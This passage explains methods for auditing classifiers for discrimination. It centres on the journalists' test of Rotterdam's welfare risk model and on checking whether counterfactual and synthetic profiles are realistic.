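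The joined versions mostly agreed closely with the real data. Disparate impact, one of the measures, divides the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the advantaged group. For sex, the best joined versions came within 0.002 of the real value on the census data and within 0.015 on the credit data. For race in the COMPAS data, the best version matched to three decimal places, but the results for age in the credit data were further off. The researchers also trained a program to tell joined rows from real ones. On one version of the census data, it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers drew every column independently, it was right 80.8% of the time.

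An auditor with a real census would probably do worse. The two tables came from the same people, so the shared column always matched, whereas a bank's customers can differ a lot from the general population. The shared columns were also unusually informative. In the census data, one of them was family relationship, where values such as "husband" and "wife" almost reveal a married person's sex. The perfect match on COMPAS used the defendant's violence risk score as the shared column, which is not in any public census.

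A second paper with the same main title, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), also calculates a range of fairness values compatible with the separate datasets, instead of relying only on an assumption about how they fit together. Its ranges consistently contained the true value, though the tests covered few variables and only one type of fairness measure.

The race that the join assigns to a person hardly matters for an attribute flip, because the tester will set it to each value in turn. The method is more useful for building the rest of the profile from public sources and for estimating how common each kind of profile is.

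### Rotterdam's risk scores

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine learning model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to give each of them a score between 0 and 1 for their risk of breaking the benefit rules. Officials ranked everyone by score, treated the top 10% as high risk, and selected an average of about 1,000 people a year for investigation. Some investigations were document checks, and others were home visits in which inspectors reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

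Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model with WIRED magazine and published the results in March 2023. Getting access took two years. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the journalists made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries and contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam would share its code. The city also gave them the list of variables, its performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists, and it handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action.

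The city refused on privacy grounds to release the training data. Instead it sent a web page with a chart of each variable's distribution, and the journalists found the underlying records in the page's source code. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, Lighthouse decided to use the records for the analysis and delete them after publication.

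The model uses 315 inputs about each person, including age, gender, relationship history, roommates, financial problems and about 20 facts about language. Of these inputs, 54 record caseworkers' judgements, and some of those are coded crudely. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED story, explains that the system turns any general comment into a 1 and an empty comment box into a 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore have the same effect on the score.

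To compute a score, the model runs these inputs through 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person, such as whether the person is female, and the result of each test determines the next one. The path through each tree ends in a number, and the model combines the 500 numbers into the final score. In training, each new tree was built to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

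Nobody can reliably work out the effect of gender by reading the model's 500 trees. The journalists had the model file, but in their main tests they only fed it profiles and recorded the scores. Someone without the file could in principle have run the same comparisons through a web form. Inside access helped mainly with preparing the profiles, because it gave the journalists real records, the meaning of each field and the rules connecting the fields. It also let them get as many scores as they wanted.

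### Two copies of every record

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. To test gender, the journalists made two copies of the whole dataset and set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other. Then they scored both copies and compared each person's two scores. One of these was the score the person would have received anyway, since the model had only two gender values.

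Lighthouse describes this as a test of controlled statistical parity. If $d = 1$ means that the system labels someone high risk, $G$ is the group and $C$ stands for all the other characteristics, the condition is

$$P(d = 1 \mid G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 \mid G = 0, C = c)$$

The journalists also tested for simple statistical parity by comparing the real men with the real women in the data. This criterion drops $C$ from the formula and requires only that the two groups have the same chance of a high-risk label.

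Because Rotterdam ranked people, the journalists needed a fixed threshold to compare the copies. They used the score that marked off the top 10% of the original training data and applied it to both the all-female and all-male copies. If they had ranked each copy separately, 10% of each would have been classed as high risk, regardless of how the model used gender. Other thresholds gave similar results.

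Women were over-represented above this line by a factor of 1.13 and men were under-represented by a factor of 0.90, so the model flagged roughly 11.3% of the records when all of them were set to "female" and 9.0% when all were set to "male". The main result for gender is that, with nothing else changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is a signed flip rate, so it could hide people whose risk rose when their record was set to "male". This is possible because a tree in this model can apply entirely different tests to men and women.

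A field such as age needs more than two copies of a profile. For the number of days someone had lived at their address, the journalists made copies with the values 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They rejected ranges such as 11 to 100 days because a decision tree splits people at an exact number. If a tree splits people at 60 days, that range includes people on both sides and blurs the effect.

Testing five exact values can miss a change in score that affects only people who have lived somewhere for 200 to 500 days. Exact values also leave few real people to compare, since few recipients have lived somewhere for exactly 1,000 days. A tester who can easily run more queries can add values between any two neighbouring ones that give different scores.

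### Fields that have to change together

Changing one field in every record can easily create impossible people. District of residence is a simple example. Rotterdam's database stored it in one field, but the model received nine, with a 1 for the person's own district and a 0 for each of the others. Programmers call this one-hot encoding. For a person moving from Noord to Delfshaven, three of the nine fields might look like this:

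| | Noord | Delfshaven | Feijenoord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the Delfshaven field changed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All district fields changed together | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the person lives in two districts. The journalists therefore changed all nine fields at once and treated them as a single characteristic.

Other fields depended on each other by definition, such as parenthood and the number of children. The journalists made one copy in which nobody was a parent and everyone had zero children, then copies in which everyone was a parent of one child, two children and so on. These copies measure the combined effect of the two fields. They cannot show which one the model uses, but for a real person the fields always change together anyway.

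The journalists found more than 130 such rules by reading the source code and examining the training data. An outsider with only an application form could guess the rule about parents and children, but would find it much harder to guess all the rules, especially those for fields based on internal records, such as the number of appointments a recipient has had with the welfare office.

The rules prevent impossible combinations but still allow many odd ones. For example, if the tester makes everyone a parent, a 64-year-old who lives with three roommates may end up with a young child. Lighthouse acknowledges that some edited records contain combinations the model would be unlikely to process in practice.

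### A synthetic copy of the data

The journalists were concerned that testing the model on its own training records might distort the results. So they also ran every test on a synthetic dataset, which they generated with a Gaussian copula, a standard type of statistical generator.

A Gaussian copula describes each field separately and then describes how pairs of fields vary together. The documentation of SDV, a Python library for generating synthetic tables, sets out the fitting in two stages. The generator first learns the distribution of every column and uses it to place each value on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $F_j(x)$ is the share of people whose value in column $j$ is no higher than $x$, and $\Phi$ is the same function for the bell curve, then the position of $x$ is

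$$z_j = \Phi^{-1}(F_j(x))$$

Someone older than 84% of the others, for example, gets a $z$ of about 1 for age. In the second stage, the generator calculates how strongly each pair of converted columns varies together. A table with 315 columns has 49,455 pairs. To invent a person, the generator draws a set of bell-curve values with these relationships and converts each back into an ordinary value, such as an age or a number of roommates.

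A generator that uses only relationships between pairs of features can miss patterns that involve three or more. For example, lone parents with young children might have a history of appointments that neither lone parents in general nor parents of young children in general share. A decision tree with nine successive splits can respond to such a pattern.

The journalists also built the rules between linked fields into the generator. It followed all but one of them, and the journalists discarded the 137 rows that broke the remaining rule. They report an overall quality score of 85.58% for the result. They don't name their software, but a score with the same name in an older version of SDV averages two comparisons with the real data, one of the distributions of individual columns and one of the relationships between pairs of columns. According to SDV's *Quality Report API*, the score leaves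 out patterns among three or more columns. A high score therefore suggests that the profiles resemble the real data on average, but it is weak evidence that any single profile is realistic.

The synthetic data also reproduced gaps in the original data. People under 27 made up about 6.9% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have contained around 880 of them, but the training data had 52. *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Versluis, 2025), found that only 1.1% of the 12,645 people in the published synthetic dataset were aged 15 to 25. Versluis compares this with 13.3% of the city's whole population, which exaggerates the shortage because the model scored only people on welfare. The 1.1% is about 139 people, more than twice the number under 27 in the training data. The generator seems to have smoothed the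 age distribution slightly, but young people remained heavily underrepresented.

Most results on the synthetic data were similar to those on the real records. This makes it less likely that the results came from a few memorised individuals, although the agreement isn't fully independent evidence because the synthetic people were modelled on the same records. The journalists could not publish the real records, but they could publish the synthetic dataset. The scripts are in Lighthouse Reports' public code repository, which is how Versluis was able to reuse them.

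### Isolated gaps and raw gaps

The raw comparison uses real people as they are, while the isolated comparison changes only the characteristic under test. For several characteristics, the two gave quite different answers:

| Characteristic | Raw comparison | Isolated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's mean score about 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | Parents over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | 1.09, for one child |
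| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as people who passed 720 days ago |

The gender gap nearly doubles in isolation, while most of the gap for parents disappears. To see how both can happen, let $s(g, c)$ be the score of a person with gender $g$ and other characteristics $c$. Write $E_W$ for an average over the real women's records and $E_M$ for an average over the real men's. The raw gap then splits into two parts:

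$$E_W[s(\text{f}, c)] - E_M[s(\text{m}, c)] = E_W[s(\text{f}, c) - s(\text{m}, c)] + \left(E_W[s(\text{m}, c)] - E_M[s(\text{m}, c)]\right)$$

The first part on the right is the effect of the gender field. The second is the gap that would remain if everyone's gender field were set to male, which comes entirely from other differences between the women and the men. With a raw gap of about 0.01 and a gender effect of about 0.02, the second part must be about −0.01, so women's other characteristics lowered their scores and hid about half of the penalty for being female. The journalists averaged the gender effect over everyone, not only over women, but the effect was fairly uniform, so this should matter little.

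Lighthouse suggests, for example, that women may have been better at Dutch than men. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men have passed the language requirement, that passing lowers a score by 0.05, and that being female raises it by 0.02. Women's better Dutch then lowers their average score by 0.01 relative to men's, so the raw gap is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

In the synthetic data, this offset was large enough to reverse the raw gap between men and women. Men were slightly more likely to be flagged, even though changing a record from male to female clearly raised its score. An auditor who saw only the raw figures would have concluded that, if anything, the model disadvantaged men.

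Parenthood raised the score, and so did parents' other characteristics. For instance, parents in the data were more likely to have been in a relationship, which also raised it. But part of the drop from 1.7 to 1.09 may have occurred because the raw figure covers parents with any number of children, while the isolated figure is based on everyone having exactly one.

A mother needs the isolated figure to find out whether her children raised her score. Checking whether investigations fall more heavily on parents requires the raw figure.

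These factors are also easy to misread because they compare a group with everyone in the data, including the group itself. Parents had an over-representation of 1.7, but they were a little more than twice as likely to be flagged as non-parents, as the Pulitzer Center story reports. In the raw figures, people with financial difficulties also had an over-representation of 1.7 and were flagged at more than twice the rate of people without such difficulties.

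Age and language had much larger effects than gender when each was changed alone. Changing only age, in ten-year steps, moved the mean score from 0.45 for the oldest to 0.559 for the youngest, a difference more than five times the gender gap. Rotterdam had also ranked age as by far the most important input in its own evaluations. The training data included only 52 young people, so the model's high scores for this group may reflect little more than those individuals' histories.

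To test the effect of language, the journalists changed all the fields that measure proficiency in Dutch at once. People were about 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when every field indicated poor Dutch as when every field indicated good Dutch. The difference was even bigger in the synthetic data. Changing one field at a time would have missed much of this effect, because information about language was spread across so many fields in the model.

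### Combining several characteristics

The model has too many inputs (315) to test every combination, so the journalists built a few archetypes, guided by the single-characteristic results and interviews with more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations. "Sara" is a single mother of two with money problems. "Yusef" is a migrant from Iraq who shares a flat in a largely migrant neighbourhood and has not passed his Dutch exam.

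For each archetype, they made a separate copy of the training data for every combination of the chosen values. The copies that varied gender and parenthood showed little interaction between the two. Being female added 0.018 to the mean score for people with children and 0.022 for people without, so if anything the effects overlapped slightly.

Once the journalists added money problems and a past relationship, mothers like Sara were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. When they also set her age to 28, more than 28% of the records scored above the threshold. For Yusef, the full set of characteristics raised the mean score to 0.544 and more than 16% of the records scored above the threshold. Part of his score came from a caseworker's doubts about his chances of finding a job. In the real data, such doubts tended to occur together with weak Dutch.

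The largest contrast was between a migrant mother and a single Dutch man. When all 12,707 records were edited to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times the share it flagged when they were edited to describe a single Dutch man. The 26% is not an estimate for real migrant mothers, because many of the records originally described men or people without children, and the remaining fields kept their original values.

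A threshold can produce large ratios from effects that add up, so a ratio of five is not enough to show that the model has a special penalty for migrant mothers. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people are above the threshold. Raising everyone's score by 0.4 standard deviations puts about 19% above it, and raising everyone's score by the same amount again puts about 31.5% above it. The second step adds more people above the threshold than the first because it moves a denser part of the curve across.

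The journalists also turned the scores into places on the city's list, which are easier for readers to understand. They started with a "mode individual", a person with the most common value in each field, adjusted to obey the rules between fields. Rotterdam had not given them the scores of all 30,000 recipients, only the mean and standard deviation, so they generated 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with those values and found where each archetype would rank. In the Pulitzer Center story, a typical 30-year-old man from Rotterdam is in place 16,815, and anyone above 27,000 is at risk of an investigation. Four changes turn him into Sara. The last column below converts the places back into scores, assuming that they come from this bell curve:

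| Change | New place | Places moved | Score change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 21,357 | 4,542 | 0.41 |
| Two children | 23,491 | 2,134 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 26,758 | 3,267 | 0.45 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 28,717 | 1,959 | 0.48 |

Gender moves him the most places in the ranking and money problems the fewest, even though money problems raise his score the most. This is because most people score near the middle of the curve, where a small increase moves him past thousands of others, while near the top there are fewer people to pass. The order of the steps also matters. If money problems had come first, they would have moved him many more places. A ranking like this shows well where someone ends up, but it is a poor way to compare the importance of the steps.

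### Limits and the city's response

The journalists could not test whether the model was accurate for each group because they did not have the outcomes of the investigations for the people in the training data. Without these, they could not compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men, or whether women and men with the same score broke the rules equally often. A group might receive higher scores because its members break the rules more often, or because the city had investigated it more, giving it a worse record. Some of the training data came from anonymous tips and from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode area.

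The training data also overrepresented people who had broken a rule. They made up about half of it, compared with around 21% of recipients whom the city had picked at random. This made scores in the training data higher than usual, which raised the threshold that the journalists derived from them. With their estimate of the threshold for the real population, the share of records flagged in the migrant mother copy rises from 26% to nearly 50%. Lighthouse expects the differences between groups to have the same direction in the wider population, which seems reasonable, but the exact ratios might differ.

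Rotterdam retrained its model every year. The results apply to the version it used in 2020 and 2021, which shared about 70% of its variables with the version from 2017 and 2018.

Rotterdam changed the model's selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, prior to the journalists' publication. A companion story republished by the Pulitzer Center reports that government-backed auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city accepted the overall findings of the journalists' test and told them that its own checks had reached similar conclusions. It also agreed that the Dutch language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have low literacy too.

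The city's code contained a script to check whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. Rotterdam said it had never run that script but had run similar tests. It was working on a replacement model without "any appearance of bias", but declined to share the details.

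## Recognising unrealistic profiles

When the journalists in Rotterdam edited every record to describe a migrant mother, some of the edited records described people who could hardly exist. Such profiles are difficult to avoid. If two inputs nearly always occur together, a tester can only find out which one a classifier uses by separating them, which means inventing people who are rare or impossible. But classifiers learn from records of real people, and that training does little to determine how they classify profiles unlike those records.

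### Three rules that agree about real people

*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) uses credit decisions to illustrate the problem, in a population where young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. One of its three classifiers uses only income, one uses only age and one uses both, but all three give nearly the same answers for real people.

To put numbers on this, suppose that half of a lender's applicants are young, half are old, and 99% have the income typical of their age:

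| Applicant | Share of real applicants | Income rule | Age rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | 49.5% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Young, high income | 0.5% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Old, low income | 0.5% | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Old, high income | 49.5% | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The rules give the same decision for 99% of applicants, so a developer who compares them on past cases will see almost no difference. Flipping age distinguishes them, because it changes no decisions under the income rule, all of them under the age rule and half of them under the combined rule. But 99% of the flipped profiles are young people with high incomes or old people with low incomes, who make up only 1% of real applicants.

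Sen and colleagues call this covariate shift in causal testing. Covariate shift usually means a mismatch between the inputs a model learned from and the inputs it later receives. Here the tester creates the mismatch by using unrealistic profiles.

Their Theorem 1 shows how little a classifier's behaviour on real people can reveal about its reliance on an attribute. Let $X$ be a random real person and $X'$ the same person after a random redraw of attribute $a$, as in average unary QII. Suppose that some region $R$ of the possible inputs satisfies

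$$P(X \in R) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P(X' \in R \text{ and } X \notin R) = \gamma$$

In words, $R$ contains few real people, but redraws often move people into it. Then for any classifier $d$ there are two others, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that each disagree with $d$ about at most a share $\varepsilon$ of real people and have

$$\text{QII}_{d_1}(a) \ge \frac{\gamma}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{QII}_{d_2}(a) \le 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

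Suppose that redraws move people into $R$ 40% of the time and that $R$ contains at most 1% of real people. Then for any classifier, even one that ignores the attribute, there is another that makes the same decision for at least 99% of real people but whose decisions the attribute influences by at least 20%.

The proof defines $d_1$ to match $d$ outside $R$ and sets its answer for each possible profile inside $R$ by a coin toss. The two can therefore differ for at most 1% of real people. When a redraw moves someone into $R$, a coin toss decides the new answer, so it has a 50% chance of differing from the old one. The average influence over all possible sets of coin tosses is therefore at least 20%, half of 40%, and at least one set must reach that average.

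The bound on $d_2$ is very loose. With the same numbers, it guarantees only that some similar classifier has an influence of at most 80%, which is already true of most classifiers. If an attribute has two equally common values, its average QII can't exceed 50%, because half of the redraws change nothing. So the theorem proves that a classifier can gain a reliance on an attribute while its decisions about real people hardly change, but not that it can lose one. Losing one is sometimes possible too. In the lender example, replacing the age rule with the income rule lowers the QII of age from 50% to zero and changes only 1% of real decisions.

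A measured flip is still correct, since the classifier did produce two different outputs. But the theorem is a reason not to assume that the result holds for the next version, because a retrained model can be just as accurate on real people while relying on different inputs.

A real classifier's answers can be hard to interpret where training records are sparse, even though they aren't random. A linear model applies the same weights to every profile, so an odd profile reveals as much about a weight as an ordinary one. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a 2019 paper, shows that this doesn't hold for random forests, which average many decision trees. When a tester changes one of two correlated inputs, the forest often bases its answer on training records that differ from the original profile in both. For example, if the tester raises the age in a young, low-income person's profile,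 the forest may use records of old people with high incomes. The change in score then partly reflects income, which the tester never changed, and age looks more important than it is.

### Contradictions in ordinary flip tests

In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) measured how often changing one attribute gives a distorted result because the new value contradicts other fields in the profile. They used census data and a model predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They randomly selected 100 test cases in which only sex had changed, then checked by hand what happened when they also adjusted the related fields.

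The plain flip reported a difference in 20.4% of the cases where the adjusted pair got equal results, and missed the difference in 27.5% of the cases where the adjusted pair got different results (consistent with 10 of 49 and 14 of 51 cases). One false alarm came from the profile of a Black male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and was listed as a "husband". Changing his sex to female moved the prediction below $50,000, but also changing "husband" to "wife" moved it back above.

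The researchers judged for themselves which profiles were unrealistic, and people can disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In a class exercise, 17 students edited a profile to make a realistic female counterpart. Some thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife.

### Checks in the order to run them

Checking starts with impossible combinations, because one broken rule is enough to reject a profile and the tester can find it without real records. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note that randomly shuffling a column can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The rules come from definitions, laws and the way the system stores its data, and a large system such as Rotterdam's, which has 130, can have many of them.

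Profiles from a statistical generator need this check too, even if the generator learned from records without errors. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, tested generators against known rules, such as that a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level can't be below the lowest. In 13 of 25 tests, more than half of the generated records broke at least one rule, and in five of those tests every record did.

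Next, the tester checks each value's format and compares the value with its permitted range, which the form or its documentation often gives. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, found that a leading generator produced fractional education levels, although the real data contained only whole numbers. A classifier might accept such a value without raising an error.

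A profile can obey every rule and still resemble nobody. To check for this, the tester can measure the distance from profile $x$ to the nearest real record $r$, after putting all the fields on comparable scales:

$$\text{distance}(x) = \min_r \sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - r_j)^2}$$

The distance from a synthetic profile to its nearest real record means little unless it is compared with the usual distance between a real record and its nearest neighbour. This comparison works best for profiles that are slightly odd in many fields, and can easily miss a single contradiction. With one-hot encoding, changing a profile's sex always moves it by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because one 1 becomes a 0 and one 0 becomes a 1. The distance is the same for a husband, where the change creates a contradiction, as for an unmarried man, where it doesn't. Counting how many real records share the suspicious pair of values,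 here "husband" and "female", helps catch such cases. For a whole batch, *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) uses α-precision, the share of synthetic records that fall where real records are dense.

The tester can then compare the distribution of each field with the real one. For a numerical field such as age, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

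$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{synthetic}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\right|$$

If 55% of the synthetic people but 30% of the real people are under 30, $D$ is at least 0.25. For a categorical field, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's synthetic and real shares. Both comparisons should leave out the attribute the tester deliberately changed.

The tester should compare correlations between fields as well as each field's distribution, because shuffling every column separately preserves the distributions but produces unrealistic profiles, such as retired children. An overall correlation can be weak even when the correlation within a subgroup is strong. In the census data that Kapar and colleagues used, the correlation between age and education was 0.03 for everyone but 0.54 for people aged 20 or younger, many of whom were still at school.

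A second classifier, trained to tell synthetic records from real ones, can check for all these differences at once. Accuracy near 50% on new records means either the profiles are realistic or the detector is weak. Kapar and colleagues compared three kinds of detector across six generators and eleven datasets. The strongest was a carefully tuned XGBoost model, which combines a sequence of decision trees. A tester who relies on a simpler detector may therefore overestimate how realistic the profiles are.

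The detector can also help explain why a profile looks unrealistic. Kapar and colleagues examined a synthetic 17-year-old woman whose schooling had ended in seventh or eighth grade. The detector gave her a 3.6% chance of being real. Neither value was strange by itself, but only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds had that level of education, and people with that level were 49 years old on average. Raising her education level and adjusting a survey weight made the detector classify her as real.

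A detector can distinguish synthetic profiles from real ones with high accuracy even if every synthetic profile could belong to a real person. For example, if a tester changes the sex on men's records to "female" and compares them with real women's records, the detector may succeed simply because the heights in the altered records are greater on average.

The system's responses can also be a sign that profiles are unrealistic. It may return an error message, or give exactly the same score to many very different profiles, which suggests a default value. The tester should record these outcomes separately, because an error counted as a refusal looks like a flip. The absence of errors is weak evidence that the profiles are realistic, since many systems score whatever they receive, and an operator could design a system to detect odd test inputs and treat them more fairly.

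Finally, the tester ranks the profiles by how odd they are and checks where in the ranking the decisions flip. If they flip only for the oddest profiles, the overall flip rate is weak evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary applicants.

An outsider without real records can still run several of these checks:

| Check | What the tester needs | Possible without real records? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible combinations | Rules about the fields | Yes |
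| Values outside the range | The form or its documentation | Yes |
| Distance to the nearest record | Real records | Only with a public substitute |
| Distributions and correlations | Real shares and cross-tabulations | Partly, from published statistics |
| Detector classifier | Real records | Only with a public substitute |
| Errors and default scores | The system's outputs | Yes |
| Flips concentrated in odd profiles | Outputs and a ranking of the profiles | Yes, with a ranking made by hand |

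The substitute could be individual census records, or a dataset joined from several public sources as in *Beyond Internal Data*. A joined dataset is a weaker reference because it can contain implausible people, which makes equally implausible test profiles look normal.

### Enforcing the rules between fields

The obvious remedy is to reject or repair every profile that breaks a rule. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) includes an example that shows why this matters. A model has separate yes-or-no fields for "male" and "female" and gives a bonus to any employee who has met their goals and is marked as male or female. If a tester changes only the "male" field for a man who has met his goals, the new profile has no sex and gets no bonus. The model then looks unfair, although every real employee who meets their goals gets the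 bonus.

Ignoring a rule about which profiles are possible can also hide unfairness. Cooper and Bousdira imagine an adoption agency that records whether the child is of the same race as each parent and whether the parents are of the same race as each other. The agency approves a couple if the child shares a race with both parents, or if the child shares a race with neither and the parents share one. Among possible families, it therefore approves every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race couple. A tester who starts with a family in which all three share a race would miss this, because changing only the field about the couple creates an impossible family that the agency still approves. Starting with a same-race couple and a child of a different race would reveal the bias, because the flipped profile is then possible and the agency rejects it.

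Some people have no valid counterpart. If the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, changing only the sex of a woman who has taken it produces an invalid profile. A flip test can then reveal nothing about her, even if the classifier refuses every woman. The tester would have to test women who have not taken leave to find the problem. In an extreme example from Cooper and Bousdira, no profile has a valid counterpart, so a classifier that copies the protected attribute passes the test. A tester who enforces rules should therefore report how many profiles had no valid counterpart.

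Flipping the sensitive attribute can make a valid profile invalid only if a rule connects that attribute with other fields.

The tester must also know the rules in advance. Even with full knowledge of the rules and the classifier, proving that no valid pair gets different decisions is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Software that solves logical formulas can still handle many such problems, but like HyFair's solver, it is no use to a black-box tester.

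Discarding profiles that break a rule takes little computation if there are few of them. If 90% of profiles break a rule, the tester needs about ten draws for each usable one. Stoian and Giunchiglia instead add a layer to the generator that moves any value that breaks a rule to the nearest permitted one, so that no output breaks the rules. The tester has to write the rules as combinations of linear inequalities. Repaired values also land on the edge of the permitted range. For example, if a patient's highest haemoglobin level is below their lowest, the repair makes the two equal, and a batch with many such repairs may contain unrealistically many patients with equal levels.

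### Editing linked fields together

For programs made of explicit rules, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes a simple procedure that flips the protected attribute and updates the fields that depend on it. This works when the tester knows which fields those are. In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) try to learn these dependencies from data.

TabChange first calculates the mutual information between the sensitive attribute and each other field. Mutual information measures how much one field reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. If none of the calculated values exceeds 0.1, TabChange flips only the sensitive attribute. In the census data, race stayed within that limit, but sex did not, because its mutual information with family relationship was 0.27.

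For attributes strongly linked to other fields, TabChange trains three neural networks. An encoder compresses each profile into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the profile from this list and a chosen value of the attribute. A third network is trained to predict the original value from the list, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction impossible. If the training succeeds, the list contains no information about the original value, such as the person's sex, and the decoder can adjust the linked fields to fit the new value.

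Dahal and Kacker compared TabChange with two other learned methods on seven datasets. They counted an edited profile as valid if it followed all the rules that an algorithm had found in the data, and if no rule-following profile from the other methods was closer to the original. TabChange had the highest share of valid profiles in 8 of 11 single-attribute tests.

However, five of TabChange's eight wins came from plain flips. It used its neural networks in six tests and won three. In one of the losses, on US health coverage data, only 1.5% of its profiles were valid, compared with 97.4% for a rival method. The results are stronger evidence for checking whether a plain flip is good enough than for using the networks.

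Even that check can fail. In a German credit dataset, neither sex nor age had a mutual information above 0.04 with any other field, but more than half of the plain flips broke a rule. Some of the rules may have been coincidences, since the dataset has only 1,000 records. Several weak links may also have combined to make a profile implausible.

Training the networks took 23 to 63 minutes per attribute and required real records. A more serious drawback is that the edited profile differs from the original in several fields. If TabChange alters someone's occupation along with their sex and the decision changes, the tester cannot tell whether the classifier relied on sex directly.

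Numerical attributes can be tested with smaller changes. Borgonovo and colleagues build on accumulated local effects, a method that changes a value only within a narrow interval around the real one. To test age, the tester changes real 25-year-olds to 30, real 30-year-olds to 35 and so on, rather than changing a 25-year-old to 70, then averages the score shift at each step and adds up the averages. Each edited profile stays close to a real person's. The method needs real people in every interval, and it doesn't work for yes-or-no attributes, which have no small steps.

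### Generating natural cases

Automatic tools for finding discrimination have often produced unrealistic profiles because they search for different outcomes without checking whether the profiles are plausible. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes how such a tool usually takes two profiles that differ only in the sensitive attribute and randomly changes their other fields to look for a pair that gets different decisions. This can produce a 10-year-old with an approved loan, an example that Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) use in *Latent Imitator* to explain why they built a generator of more realistic profiles.

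Latent Imitator uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It generates a million profiles from random lists of numbers and uses the tested classifier to label them all. It then estimates which lists produce profiles near the classifier's decision boundary, adjusts each list towards that boundary in a single step, generates new profiles from the adjusted lists and flips the protected attribute.

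On four datasets, Latent Imitator produced an average of 9.42 times as many discriminatory cases as six earlier tools, and worked 8.71 times as fast. The researchers also scored how closely the generated cases matched the real data, in single columns and in pairs of columns. In tests of neural networks, Latent Imitator scored between 80% and 83%, while three earlier black-box tools averaged between 49% and 58%. Across all six comparisons, its score was an average of 19.65 percentage points higher.

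However, Latent Imitator changes only the protected attribute in its last step. Xiao and colleagues justified this by noting that protected attributes had low average correlations with other fields, such as 0.09 in the census data. But an average over many fields can hide one strong link, and the census data also contain the "husband" and "wife" labels that caused the false alarm in *FairLay-ML*. So Latent Imitator makes more natural base profiles, but not necessarily more natural flipped copies. It also needs real records to train the generator and at least a million answers from the classifier, far more than most websites would give an outsider.

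### Reporting results by plausibility

A tester can keep the odd profiles and report them separately. Suppose that a tester submits 1,000 profiles with their flipped copies and sorts the pairs into three groups:

| Flipped profile | Pairs | Decisions changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles real records | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Possible but unusual | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Breaks a rule | 100 | 58 | 58% |
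| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The overall flip rate of 10% is misleading because more than half of the changed decisions involve people who can't exist. Discarding the last group would lower the rate to 4.7%, but it would also hide the classifier's strong reaction to contradictions. Reporting by group makes each rate less certain because it rests on fewer pairs. The tester should define the groups before seeing the results, to avoid moving inconvenient flips into the "impossible" group.

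Operators can go further and train the classifier on edited profiles. Sen and colleagues let an expert choose an attribute with a suspicious influence, generate profiles in which that attribute varies independently, label them with the right decisions and retrain. This should work because, by their Theorem 2, if two classifiers disagree about at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of real people and a share $\varepsilon_2$ of edited profiles, their influences differ by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. In tests on three datasets, the influences moved towards those of a reference model, and accuracy on real data did not fall. But the reference model also supplied the labels, whereas a real lender would need someone to decide whether to lend to a kind of applicant it has hardly ever seen.

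### Whether an impossible profile counts as evidence

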